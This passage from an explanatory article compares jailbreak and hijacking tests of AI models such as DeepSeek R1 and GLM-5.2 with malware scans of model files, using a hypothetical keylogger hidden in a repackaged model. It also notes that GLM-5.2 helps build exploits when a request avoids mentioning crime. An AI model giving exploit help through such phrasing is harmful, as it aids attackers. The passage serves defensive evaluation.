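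Retraining is another option when the weights are public. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Huawei, as one of its developers, says it blocks nearly all common threats, but the retrained weights would need new tests.

A company that follows NowSecure's advice and replaces the app with its own copy of R1 stops sending chats to DeepSeek, but it becomes responsible for filtering R1's answers. It also has to check that the file it downloaded is genuine and contains no added code.

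### Why passing one test is no assurance about the other

A jailbreak test evaluates a model's answers, while a malware scan examines code. The impostor packages did not use R1, so they would have stolen just as many passwords if R1 had refused all 50 of Cisco's requests. R1 also did not become harder to jailbreak when PyPI removed the packages.

The same is true when the model and the malware are in one file. Suppose a criminal takes GLM-5.2, which resisted every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried, repackages it in a format that can contain code, and adds a keylogger without changing the weights. The copy would score the same as the original on CAISI's tests, but it would infect the computer of anyone who loaded it. A scanner might catch the keylogger, but a clean scan of the original file would not reveal that GLM-5.2 helps build exploits when the request doesn't mention a crime.

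A pass also applies only to what the testers examined. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, and it warns that tests through the developer's service could give different results. A company that gets the model elsewhere should scan its own copy, then repeat the jailbreak and hijacking tests with the filters and tools it plans to use.
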